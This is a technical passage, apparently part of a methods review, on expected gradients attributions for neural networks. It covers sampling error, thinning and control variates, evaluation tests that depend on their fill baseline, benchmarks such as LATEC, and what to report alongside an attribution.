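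Thinning has weaker theoretical support for expected gradients than for Shapley values. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a model's mean output when some features are absent. Expected gradients averages gradients instead of outputs, and a model with bounded outputs can have very steep gradients. The case for thinning here therefore depends on experiments.

Thinning also doesn't reduce path error. Suppose it cuts the baselines' part of the standard error by 35% in the running example. With 200 baselines, the first feature's standard error then falls only from 0.51 to 0.49 if path positions are random, but from 0.17 to 0.11 if they are midpoints.

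SHAP's GradientExplainer can undo some of the benefit of thinning because it draws baselines at random from the background set. With 100 thinned rows and 200 draws, it uses some rows several times and others not at all. The thinned set is better balanced than a random set of the same size, but drawing from it at random loses some of that balance. To get the full benefit, the user has to use every thinned row equally often. Someone who can already draw from the entire training set gains nothing by thinning it and then sampling at random from the thinned rows.

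The kernel compares rows by their features and does not use the model. If a network depends mainly on one feature out of hundreds, thinning may therefore balance the others well and that one poorly. The features also need sensible scales, and Baniecki and colleagues warn that categorical features can be a problem. For ImageNet photographs, they thinned the images by a network's internal representation instead of by pixels. They tested how well the subset matched the data but did not test the attributions.

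### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity that is correlated with the one being estimated and whose true average is known. If its sample average is too high, the estimate of the first quantity's average is probably off too, and the user can correct for this.

Hentschel describes two control variates in the appendix on Canonical Integrated Gradients, and both also work for expected gradients. The first uses the gradient at the input, $\nabla f(x)$. If the model were linear, the attribution of feature $i$ from baseline $x'$ would be

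$$L_i(x') = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i) .$$

The method computes the average of $L_i(x')$ over all the baselines exactly, using one gradient call and the mean of the baselines. It then uses the sampled baselines only to estimate the average of the remainder, $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') - L_i(x')$. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so the result is exact with any number of sampled baselines.

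For the running example, this control variate makes the estimate worse. The slope is 4 at $x_1 = 3$ but −2 at a typical baseline of 0, because the parabola turns at 1. The linear approximation varies with the baseline in the wrong direction, so subtracting it raises the between-baseline variance from 6 to 38. Hentschel presents the control variate as optional and mainly for smooth models. This model is smooth, so smoothness is not enough, and the model has to be close to linear between the baselines and the input.

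The remedy is to subtract $c\,L_i$ instead of $L_i$ and choose the coefficient $c$ from the data. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) gives the best $c$ as the covariance between the control variate $L_i$ and the quantity it is subtracted from, divided by the variance of $L_i$. This choice multiplies the original variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. In the running example the best coefficient is −0.5, which lowers the between-baseline variance from 6 to 2.

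Hentschel's second control variate is the model's output at the baseline, whose mean over the whole background set can be computed with only forward passes. Suppose the path integrals are exact and the sampled baselines have a mean output of 2.3, while the true mean is 2. The attributions then sum to 2.7 instead of 3. The method adds the missing 0.3, dividing it among the features according to how strongly each one's attribution varies with the baseline's output. For this model, the best division is 6/7 to the first feature and 1/7 to the second. This division lowers the first feature's between-baseline variance from 6 to 0.86.

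The table shows the first feature's standard error with 200 baselines and one gradient call per baseline. It leaves out the small amount of computation the corrections need.

| Control variate | Random path positions | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Gradient at the input, subtracted in full | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Gradient at the input, best coefficient | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Output at the baseline, best coefficients | 0.48 | 0.07 |

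Like thinning, the correction helps little until the path error is small. The best coefficients also have to be estimated, and estimating them from the same draws that they correct introduces a small bias, which Hentschel avoids by using a separate pilot sample. After the second correction, exact path integrals always give attributions with the right sum, so a user can no longer use that sum to judge whether the baselines were representative.

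Hentschel reports no experiment with either control variate, so it is uncertain how well they work on trained networks. The nearest evidence comes from Goldwasser and Hooker, who applied the idea to Shapley values on five tabular datasets. In the version closest to expected gradients, which draws absent features independently of the present ones, they used a quadratic approximation of the model around the input. For neural networks, this reduced the variance of one sampling method by 4% to 76%, while the effect on another ranged from a 1% increase to an 86% reduction. They think the approximation fails where a network's slopes are steep and change quickly. The reduction predicted from the estimated correlation was close to the actual one, so a pilot run can show whether the correction is worthwhile.

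### The runtime comparison on house prices

Hentschel also reports that explaining 1,000 predictions on the Ames house price data took 18.7 seconds with expected gradients and 1.5 seconds with Canonical Integrated Gradients, which uses baselines with near-neutral predictions rather than a control variate.

| Method | Baselines | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1,000 | 18.7 |
| Canonical, all training houses | 1,465 | 17.6 |
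| Canonical, most heavily weighted houses | 123 | 1.5 |

Changing the target distribution saves almost no time by itself, as the second row shows. The saving comes from dropping houses with little weight, which is possible because the neutral distribution concentrates on relatively few houses. Expected gradients weights every house equally, so it has no low-weight houses to drop. Average attributions from the reduced set had a correlation of 0.99997 with those from the full set. Even 36 baselines gave a correlation of 0.997 in 0.45 seconds. However, a correlation between averages can hide larger errors in single predictions.

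At the same speed per baseline, expected gradients with 123 random baselines would have taken about 2.3 seconds. It would have been less precise than with 1,000, but Hentschel doesn't compare the two methods at equal precision on these data. On the handwritten digits, the canonical method used only 23 of the 1,257 training images, an apparent saving of 98%. But expected gradients needed only about 1.08 times as many baselines as the canonical method with its full set of weights to reach the same precision. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from comparing a small set of baselines with a very large one. Switching to the neutral distribution doesn't produce the expected gradients attribution faster, because it changes the quantity being estimated.

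### One draw per example during training

Erion and colleagues use one draw per example when they train a network with a penalty on its attributions, and rely on the sampling errors averaging out. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so errors in different directions largely cancel over thousands of steps. Ordinary training relies on the same effect when it estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of examples.

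This argument is exact only if the penalty is linear in the attributions. Suppose the penalty is the square of the first feature's attribution in the running example. The true value is $2^2 = 4$, but the average penalty from single draws is $4 + 52 = 56$, because squaring adds the sampling variance of 52. More training steps don't remove this excess, but more draws per example reduce it. With 32 draws, the average is $4 + 52/32$, or about 5.6. Training with one draw therefore also pushes the network towards gradients that vary less between baselines and along the path, which may be useful but isn't part of the penalty the user specified.

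All three penalties in Erion and colleagues' paper are nonlinear. One sums the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. The other two use each feature's mean absolute attribution, either to make related genes similarly important or to concentrate importance in a few features. The networks trained with these penalties improved on the intended measures, so one draw can work in practice, but more draws may work better.

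Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, tested this by repeating the experiment that concentrates importance in a few features. They trained a network on 200 random samples of 100 people to predict from medical data whether a person will be alive ten years later. Its predictions improved with more draws per example. Their own method removes the constant bias terms from the network so that a single gradient gives the exact integrated gradients attribution from an all-zero baseline. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match this method and did slightly better with more, but on a large image network, training with 32 draws took about 130 times as long as training with their method.

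One draw is far too few to explain a single prediction. In the running example, one draw for the first feature has a standard error of 7.2 around a true value of 2, and about 30% of draws have the wrong sign. Hesse and colleagues measured single-draw attributions on ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, an early image classifier. They blurred part of each image, either keeping or removing the pixels that a method ranked highest, and measured how the network responded.

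| Method | Gradient calls | Keep most positive pixels (higher is better) | Keep largest absolute values (higher is better) | Remove largest absolute values (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.57 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 4.92 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | 3.62 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |

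The first two rows differ in their baselines as well as in the number of calls, so sampling noise explains only part of the gap between them. The comparison with the plain gradient is fairer because both methods use one call. A single draw of expected gradients is better than the plain gradient at finding pixels that support the predicted class. When the test ranks pixels by absolute attribution, the single draw is slightly worse than the plain gradient at choosing which pixels to keep, and barely better than chance at choosing which to remove.

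## Whether averaging over baselines improves attributions in tests

Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary trained network, so researchers usually test a method by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. Expected gradients does better than integrated gradients in most of these tests. It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from averaging, because every test has to replace the removed features with something, and the choice of replacement favours some methods over others.

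### Eighteen metrics on synthetic data

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on the synthetic dataset from their convergence test, which has 60 features, some highly correlated. They trained a network on 900 examples to predict a linear function of the features and used another 100 for the tests.

Their 18 metrics are all the combinations of three choices. A metric either keeps the top-ranked features or removes them. It ranks features by their positive, negative or absolute attributions. It replaces a missing feature with its mean, a value resampled from the data, or a value imputed from the other features. For example, the metric that keeps positive features and fills with means replaces features one at a time, starting with the one whose attribution is least positive. If the ranking is right, the features that raise the output stay longest, so the output rises as the others are replaced.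 The score is the area under the curve of the output as features are replaced, and higher is better on all 18 metrics. The table shows this metric along with the worst and best results for expected gradients relative to integrated gradients.

| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient at the input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, fill with mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
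| Keep absolute, impute | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, impute | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Expected gradients beats integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 metrics and loses on the other by 0.001. The median lead is about 2%, and the largest is 7%.

In the first row, the gain from the plain gradient to integrated gradients is more than fifty times the gain from integrated to expected gradients, so most of the total gain comes from using a reference at all. On a linear model, a feature's plain gradient is its weight, which is the same for every example and so can't show whether a particular example's value raises or lowers the output. Integrated and expected gradients both show this because they multiply the weight by the difference between the feature's value and a reference.

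Averaging over baselines also has little room to improve attributions on this dataset. On a linear model, expected gradients equals integrated gradients with the mean input as the baseline, and these features have a mean of zero. If integrated gradients used the usual all-zero baseline, the two methods could differ only because of sampling error and the network's nonlinearity.

Erion and colleagues report that the advantage is significant, with $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ on a one-tailed binomial test, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin, $(18 + 1)/2^{18}$. But the metrics are not independent, because they all use the same data and attributions, and metrics that differ only in their fill evaluate the same ranking. If the three fills always agreed, there would be only six comparisons, and six wins out of six would have a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. Even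 those six would not be independent. Repeating the test on new datasets and retrained networks would be more informative than adding metrics.

Erion and colleagues also ran the same metrics on a second dataset, whose 60 features are independent. Expected gradients matched or beat the other methods on all 18 metrics, again by small margins (4.096 against 4.055 on the first metric in the table). The target was linear there too, so this result does not show how the methods compare on a strongly nonlinear model.

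### Removing pixels from photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tests a more complicated model, the Inception V4 image classifier. Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs using each of their baselines. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with either a mean value or a blurred copy and tracked the network's score for the correct class, taking a faster fall as a sign of a better ranking.

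Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. A blurred baseline did equally well, but only when the test also removed pixels by blurring. Gaussian noise centred on the input also averages over many draws, but it was not reported as one of the strong baselines. So the choice of distribution seems to matter as well as the averaging.

A second test removed a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this is because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph, where the centre of mass of random noise also falls.

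Every method used 500 samples per image, which puts baseline distributions at a disadvantage because expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients. In the running example, 500 random draws leave the first feature with a standard error of 0.32 on an attribution of 2. Such errors change the ranking of pixels with similar attributions, so the test may understate how well training images would do as baselines with more samples. The comparison is still fair for someone limited to 500 gradient calls per image.

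### A label hidden in the corner

Sturmfels and colleagues show that looking at attribution maps is an unreliable way to judge them. They altered the MNIST handwritten digits by giving each image a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the label, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

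An edge detector followed by smoothing doesn't use the network, but it produces a map that traces the digit, which a person would expect to matter. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlights the patch. A reviewer who preferred the more sensible-looking map would choose the edge detector.

The demonstration shows that expected gradients responds to what the network has learned, but it does not include integrated gradients. The two methods would differ most on images of a 0, where the patch is black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the patch no attribution, however much the network relied on it. Expected gradients can attribute some of the output to the patch because most training images, which serve as its baselines, have a brighter one.

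### Tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets covering human movement, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending, with 11 to 561 features each. They combined six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and recorded the fall in F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that accounts for uneven class sizes.

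No baseline was best in every test on tabular data. On average, a constant, a blurred input, Gaussian noise around the input and an "expectation" baseline taken from training data all did well. Uniform noise and the valid input farthest from the one being explained often failed to beat a random baseline. Uniform noise had been one of the best choices on photographs, so the ranking of baselines on images does not hold for tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise poorly approximates the varied distributions of tabular features.

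They take the results as a sign that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data. The evidence for this is mixed. Their Gaussian noise baseline did well even though it is centred on each input and so follows that input rather than the population. The constant baseline also did well, but they had standardised the continuous features to a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, it equalled the mean of those features, which would explain why it did about as well as the expectation baseline.

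Haug and colleagues do not test expected gradients by name. They describe the expectation baseline as an expectation over a sample of training rows. For integrated gradients, this could mean one run from the average row instead of an average over many runs. The results are therefore better evidence about which baselines suit tabular data than about whether averaging helps.

### The test has its own baseline

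The value a test substitutes for a removed feature is itself a baseline. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(5, 3)$ and the population mean is $(4, 0)$. Integrated gradients from zero gives $(5, 3)$ and ranks the first feature higher, while expected gradients gives $(1, 3)$ and ranks the second higher. If the test replaces removed features with zero, removing the first lowers the output from 8 to 3 and removing the second lowers it to 5, so integrated gradients scores better. If the test uses the population mean instead, removing the first lowers the output to 7 and removing the second lowers it to 5, so expected gradients scores better. Both rankings are correct for their own baselines, and the method that scores better is the one whose baseline matches the test's.

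*Back to the Baseline* compares more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and replacing deleted pixels with fills that include constant values, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods under the deletion test changes substantially with the fill, so someone could choose a fill that favours a particular method.

The paper also proves that the problem exists for linear models. With zero as the fill, methods that rank features by weight times value, including integrated gradients from zero, get the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise to a feature, the effect depends only on the feature's weight, and the paper concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal. Its proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature on average, so the lowest score comes from removing the features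 with the most negative weights first. The paper's main point still holds, because different rankings are optimal for the two fills. By the same reasoning, expected gradients is optimal on a linear model when the fill is the mean of its baselines.

The insertion test, which starts from an image made entirely of fill, gives more stable rankings. *Back to the Baseline* argues that this stability is misleading. On average, 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from anything in the training data, so the test mainly rewards methods that quickly turn the fill into something the network recognises. Most of the deletion score comes from more realistic images. Subtracting one score from the other, as the DiffID metric does, does not reliably solve the problem. In the paper's tests with 10 fills and 12 methods, the DiffID ranking still depended on the fill.

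### A fill made for the model

A good fill for removed pixels should remove information without making the image unusual for the network. *Back to the Baseline* measures how unusual an image is by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, and finds that existing fills that do better on one aim do worse on the other. Filling in the pixels with a generative model does not solve the problem. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace removed snow with more snow, and the snow will wrongly appear not to matter.

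The proposed remedy is a separate fill image for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer to zero, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of real photographs. This image balances the two aims better than the existing fills. But the search may not find the best image, and zero activations do not guarantee a neutral prediction, because the last layer's constant terms can still favour some classes. The image is also a single baseline, so an attribution method that used a similar image as its own baseline would have an advantage.

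Another approach, by Sara Hooker and colleagues, removes the top-ranked features from the training data as well and trains a new network, so that the network is trained on inputs altered in the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that correlated features can make this test give wrong results. Suppose a model uses only the first of two nearly identical features, and the attributions correctly show this. A network retrained without the first feature can use the second instead and do just as well, so the test would count the correct attributions as bad.

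Tests can rank explanations differently even when they use the same fill. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria correspond to keeping and removing features. Suppose the score is $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.5\,x_3$, with all three features equal to 1 and zero as the fill. Keeping only the first feature gives a score of 1, compared with the original 1.5, while keeping only the third gives 0.5, so the keeping test ranks the first higher. But removing the first leaves the score unchanged, because the second feature keeps the maximum at 1, while removing the third lowers the score to 1, so the removal test ranks the third higher.

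Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers need to justify their choice of test by the setting in which people will use the explanation. This suggests a way to choose a test despite the circularity. If a rejected applicant wants to be compared with accepted applicants, the test should fill in removed features with values from accepted applicants. The test then checks whether the attributions answer the applicant's question, although it can't show that the question was the right one.

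### Larger benchmarks

The broadest test that includes expected gradients is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It tests 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, covering 7,560 combinations of settings. Klein and colleagues name expected gradients as the top performer and note that none of the related studies they reviewed had examined it.

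The metrics often conflict, but less so for expected gradients. Klein and colleagues tested, for each method, whether the metrics' rankings agreed more closely than random rankings would. They did in a large majority of cases for expected gradients on images, but in only about 27% for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods.

This is stronger evidence than 18 related metrics on one synthetic dataset, though it has limits. LATEC reports ranks, so a lead of 2% counts the same as a lead of 50%. Many of its accuracy metrics remove pixels and must fill them with other values. Six of the 20 metrics measure stability under small changes, which doesn't imply accuracy, because a map that ignored the model would be perfectly stable.

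Benchmarks also sometimes use the same name for different methods. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* describes its GradientSHAP as adding Gaussian noise to the input, which changes what the method estimates.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can avoid removal tests by checking attributions against a model whose workings they know. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small handcrafted networks that each isolate one behaviour, such as a weighted sum or a feature that cancels another. Lee, Wong and colleagues tested integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values but not expected gradients.

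Their correct answers are also relative to a baseline, usually zero. With a zero baseline, the correct attribution in the weighted-sum network is the weight times the feature's value. Expected gradients would subtract the feature's mean first, which would count as an error on the benchmark. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* illustrates the size of this effect with simulated data. A feature with a slope of 1 and a mean of 2 has an average contribution of 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from the mean. The paper argues that much of the disagreement between methods comes from such differences in what they measure, and less of it from differences in quality.

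Knowing how a network works does not determine how to divide credit for an interaction between features. On the networks in which one feature switches another's weight, integrated gradients had an error of 0.000 and sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. On the networks with cancelling features, integrated gradients had the larger error, 0.175 compared with 0.055. Lee and colleagues attribute the second result to gradients that vanish when one feature cancels another. A similar benchmark could test expected gradients fairly if it calculated the correct answers from the same baseline distribution that the method uses.

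### Many baselines against one good one

In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of averaging. They ran IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients that reweights the steps along the path, with either one baseline or an equal-weight average over six: black, white, two colours taken from the image and two images of random noise. The table shows averages over seven networks. Overlap measures how well the top-ranked pixels match the outline of the object.

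| IDGI with | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.0695 | 0.5323 |
| Six baselines, equal weights | 0.0526 | 0.6121 |

Averaging improved both scores but required six times as many path integrals. The comparison doesn't include separate results for each of the six baselines, so part of the gain may come from reducing the influence of a poor one.

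Tran and colleagues' main proposal is to weight the baselines unequally. For each baseline, they count how many top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the network's score, and they give more weight to baselines that need fewer. On ordinary integrated gradients, this lowered the average deletion score from 0.0575 with equal weights to 0.0428, but took 5.7 times as long. The improvement is partly circular, because they used deletion tests both to choose the weights and to evaluate them.

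The overlap score, which is computed without removing pixels, also rose from 0.407 to 0.455. But it assumes that the network relies on the object. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on images whose backgrounds predicted the class, the share of integrated gradients attribution inside the object fell from 95% to 53%. Those networks had learned to use the background, so the lower share described them more accurately.

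Similarly, earlier sections showed that expected gradients beat integrated gradients in the Local Path Integration tests, but that averaging added little to a well-chosen single baseline on the medical scans and handwritten digits. Averaging is therefore a good default when no single input is an obvious reference, but the tests don't show that it improves on a baseline that already suits the question.

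A direct test would compare expected gradients with the best single baseline for the same question, on nonlinear models and with several fills. It would report results both for equal numbers of gradient calls and for enough calls to make sampling error negligible. The methods would also have to explain the same output, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires in its own comparisons. Otherwise, if one method explained raw scores and the other probabilities, the resulting difference could be mistaken for an effect of the baselines.

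## Checking and reporting an attribution averaged over baselines

When an attribution averaged over baselines is close to zero, either the feature made little difference in every comparison or it made large differences that cancelled. For example, if the model is $f = x_1$, the input is 0, and the baselines −1 and +1 are equally likely, the integrated gradients attribution is 1 from the first baseline and −1 from the second. Expected gradients therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0, the same as it would for a model that ignores $x_1$.

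The two models differ in the standard deviation of their single-baseline attributions, which is 1 for $f = x_1$ and 0 for the model that ignores the feature, however many samples the user draws. Drawing more samples makes the average more precise but doesn't distinguish the models. Each draw for $f = x_1$ gives 1 or −1, so the standard error is 0.1 with 100 draws and 0.01 with 10,000. A user could correctly report an attribution of 0.00 ± 0.01, although no single baseline gives an attribution near 0.

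The zero is correct, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. The same was true of the 45-year-old loan applicant, whose age got an attribution of zero.

### Attributions from individual baselines

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) recommend checking the distribution of single-baseline attributions before relying on their mean, at least by plotting it and computing its variance and interquartile range. They use Shapley values, but the advice applies equally to expected gradients. They also give a 95% confidence interval for the mean, based on its standard error.

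In the main example, a tree-based model predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. It predicts 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, compared with an average of 151. The mean attribution is 47 for temperature and only 3 for the hour of the day, but the hour has the largest absolute attribution in over 60% of the single-baseline comparisons.

With 100 baselines, the confidence interval for the hour's attribution runs from −36 to 15 rentals. With the full test set, it runs from 0.0 to 5.1, a tenth as wide. The first interval implies that the attribution varies between baselines with a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, which a larger sample would not reduce.

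To summarise the distribution, Merrick and Taly sorted the baselines into five groups with similar attributions, using k-means clustering.

| Share of baselines | Mean prediction | Hour | Temperature | Other three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 9 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 9 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 31 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −26 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 24 |
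| All | 151 | 3 | 47 | 10 |

The hour adds 140 rentals relative to the quietest group and subtracts 247 relative to the busiest. Its mean attribution of 3 rentals is not close to the value for any group. Temperature has a positive attribution in all five groups, so its mean is a better summary.

A small mean can also come from a large effect in a few comparisons. Merrick and Taly's second model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. For one person with a low predicted chance of earning that much, capital gains have a mean attribution of −0.03. Nearly all of this comes from 4.4% of the baselines, where the attribution averages −0.70. A plot of the attributions for individual baselines would distinguish this pattern from cancellation, but a standard deviation alone would not.

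Merrick and Taly chose five groups arbitrarily, and k-means produces as many groups as the user requests, even if the data have no natural clusters. It makes sense to look at the plot first and to check that a fresh sample of baselines gives similar groups. The user also has to inspect the rows to find out what the baselines in a group have in common, such as whether the quietest group consists mostly of night hours.

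To get these distributions for a neural network, the user needs an accurate path integral for each baseline. One random path position per baseline is not enough, because the result also varies with the position. In the running example, $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ at the input $(3, 1)$, single draws for the first feature have a standard deviation of 7.2, compared with 2.4 for the exact single-baseline attributions. The exact attributions have a mean of 2 and a median of 2.9, and 16% of them are negative. Running integrated gradients from 200 baselines with 50 points each takes 10,000 gradient calls, which is practical for a few important predictions.

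### Rankings that change between runs

Small sampling errors can change which feature ranks first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained model fixed and repeated each Kernel SHAP estimate of the Shapley values five times, with a different sample of 100 background rows each time. For a transformer network trained on the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Choosing the rows by kernel thinning reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

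The attributions looked stable on every dataset when measured by overall distance. Hwang and colleagues compared the differences between runs with those between randomly generated attributions, and almost none exceeded this reference level. But when two features have nearly equal attributions, a small change is enough to swap their ranks. A user who names a main reason for a decision should therefore check the standard error of the difference between the top two features' attributions. This check is needed even when the model is confident, since the rankings also changed for predictions with probabilities above 90% or below 10%.

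Agreement between runs doesn't show that the baselines are the right ones either. Some users replace the background data with a few k-means cluster centres, which made the explanations much more stable in Hwang and colleagues' tests. But on the credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training set. The difference exceeded the random reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with cluster centres and 6% with randomly chosen rows. Merrick and Taly's clustering doesn't have this problem, because they compute attributions from real rows and then group the results.

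Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of explanations over repeated runs. That distribution describes sampling error, so it narrows as each run uses more baselines. For $f = x_1$, runs with many baselines would all give an attribution near 0, but the report would still need to include the spread across baselines.

### Stating only the rankings that hold throughout

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge and colleagues propose making no claim about a feature when equally good explanations give conflicting results for it. They keep the baselines fixed and compare the attributions of all models whose error is below a chosen limit. They report the sign of a feature's attribution only if it is the same for all of these models, and they rank one feature above another only if that order holds for every model. Some pairs remain unranked, so the result is a partial order.

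Five networks trained on simulated data illustrate this. The first two features play identical roles in the data, but four networks rank the second above the first, and the fifth, which has the second-lowest test error, reverses them. The average attributions over the five networks are 3.90 for the first feature and 4.65 for the second, which suggests a difference that the true function doesn't have. The partial order leaves these two features unranked and places both above the third. It omits the fourth, which has no effect in the true function, because the sign of its attribution differs between networks.

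The same caution applies to real data. Laberge and colleagues left garage area out of their explanation for the cheapest house in a set of sale prices. The house has no garage, and the attribution seemed clearly negative, but its sign varied when they allowed models with an error up to $200 higher than the best model's. Their exact calculations cover additive models, kernel regression and random forests. With neural networks, a user can only train several and compare them, which may miss some of the disagreement.

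One could apply the rule to baselines and rank two features only if every baseline gives the same order, but a single unusual baseline can then prevent a ranking, so fewer pairs can be ranked as the sample grows. Requiring agreement from, say, 90% of the baselines avoids this but can produce contradictory rankings. Suppose three baselines rank three features as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Two thirds of them place A above B, two thirds place B above C, and two thirds place C above A. With a 90% rule, such a cycle needs at least ten features. It is simpler to report the share of baselines that support each comparison of interest.

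Agreement across baselines also doesn't show that another model would give similar attributions. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did. With about 45,000 rows, resampling had the larger effect. A claim about the data, rather than about one trained model, therefore requires testing several models.

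### Two averages of absolute attributions

Cancellation also affects global summaries, which usually rank features by an average of absolute values. Hentschel points out that the result depends on when the user takes the absolute value. One option is to average over baselines first and then average the absolute values over inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\mathrm{IG}_i(x_j, x')]\,\big| .$$

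The other is to take the absolute value for each baseline before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|\mathrm{IG}_i(x_j, x')|\,\big] .$$

The second is never smaller than the first, and the two can rank features differently even for a linear model. For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is an independent standard normal variable. Inputs and baselines come from the same distribution.

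| Average | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over baselines, then absolute value | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Absolute value for each baseline, then average | 1.00 | 1.13 |

The first average measures how far a feature typically moves a prediction from the mean output. The second measures how much the feature typically contributes to the difference between two randomly chosen cases. Both are valid, but a chart labelled "mean absolute attribution" could show either. Hentschel uses the first so that the summary describes the same attributions as the individual explanations.

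In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) take absolute values before averaging in a related setting. They look for the internal components of a language model, such as single neurons, that matter for a behaviour. They estimate a component's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the component's activations on two prompts, then average the absolute effects over many pairs of prompts so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. This suits their purpose because they then test the highest-ranked components directly. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary test, but an underestimate could make them miss an important component.

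The second average needs an accurate path integral for each baseline, because noise along the path inflates the absolute values and adding more baselines does not correct this.

### What to report

The earlier credit example shows what another person needs to reproduce and judge a result. The applicant has an income of 40 (in thousands) and two missed payments, which gives a score of 20. Suppose accepted applicants' incomes are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and their missed payments have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

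| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did this application score lower than accepted applications? |
| Output and its scale | Credit score in points |
| Population | All applications accepted last year |
| Sampling | 2,500 rows drawn at random with replacement |
| Mean output over the population | 48 |
| Computation | One random path position per baseline, no added noise; seed and software version |
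| Attributions ± standard error | Income −10.2 ± 0.3; missed payments −17.9 ± 0.1 |
| Spread across baselines | Income 15; missed payments 5 |
| Sign changes | Income is positive for 25% of baselines |

Readers can use the mean output to check the total. The attributions sum to −28.1, and the true difference is $20 - 48 = -28$. Readers can also see from the spread and sign changes that a quarter of accepted applicants had a lower income than this one, which the average of −10.2 does not show.

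For a classifier, the report has to state whether the attributions are in probability or log-odds. From a starting probability of 50%, an attribution of 0.2 means a rise to 70% if it is in probability but only to 55% if it is in log-odds. A seed reproduces the draws only with the same software and the same background rows in the same order, so the rows need to be available too.

If the baselines have unequal weights $w_j$, the comparison effectively uses fewer cases than there are baselines. In his companion paper on Shapley values, Hentschel recommends also reporting the effective number of baselines, $1/\sum_j w_j^2$. For example, if one baseline has half the weight and 50 others share the rest equally, the effective number is about 4.

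The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 overlaps with much of the table above. It includes the scalar output, the baseline distribution, the number of samples, the seeds and variance estimates. It also covers items missing from the table, including what counts as a feature, whether a display shows signed or absolute values, and known failure modes that apply. The checklist also includes a test of faithfulness or stability and a check that the attributions change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised. They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

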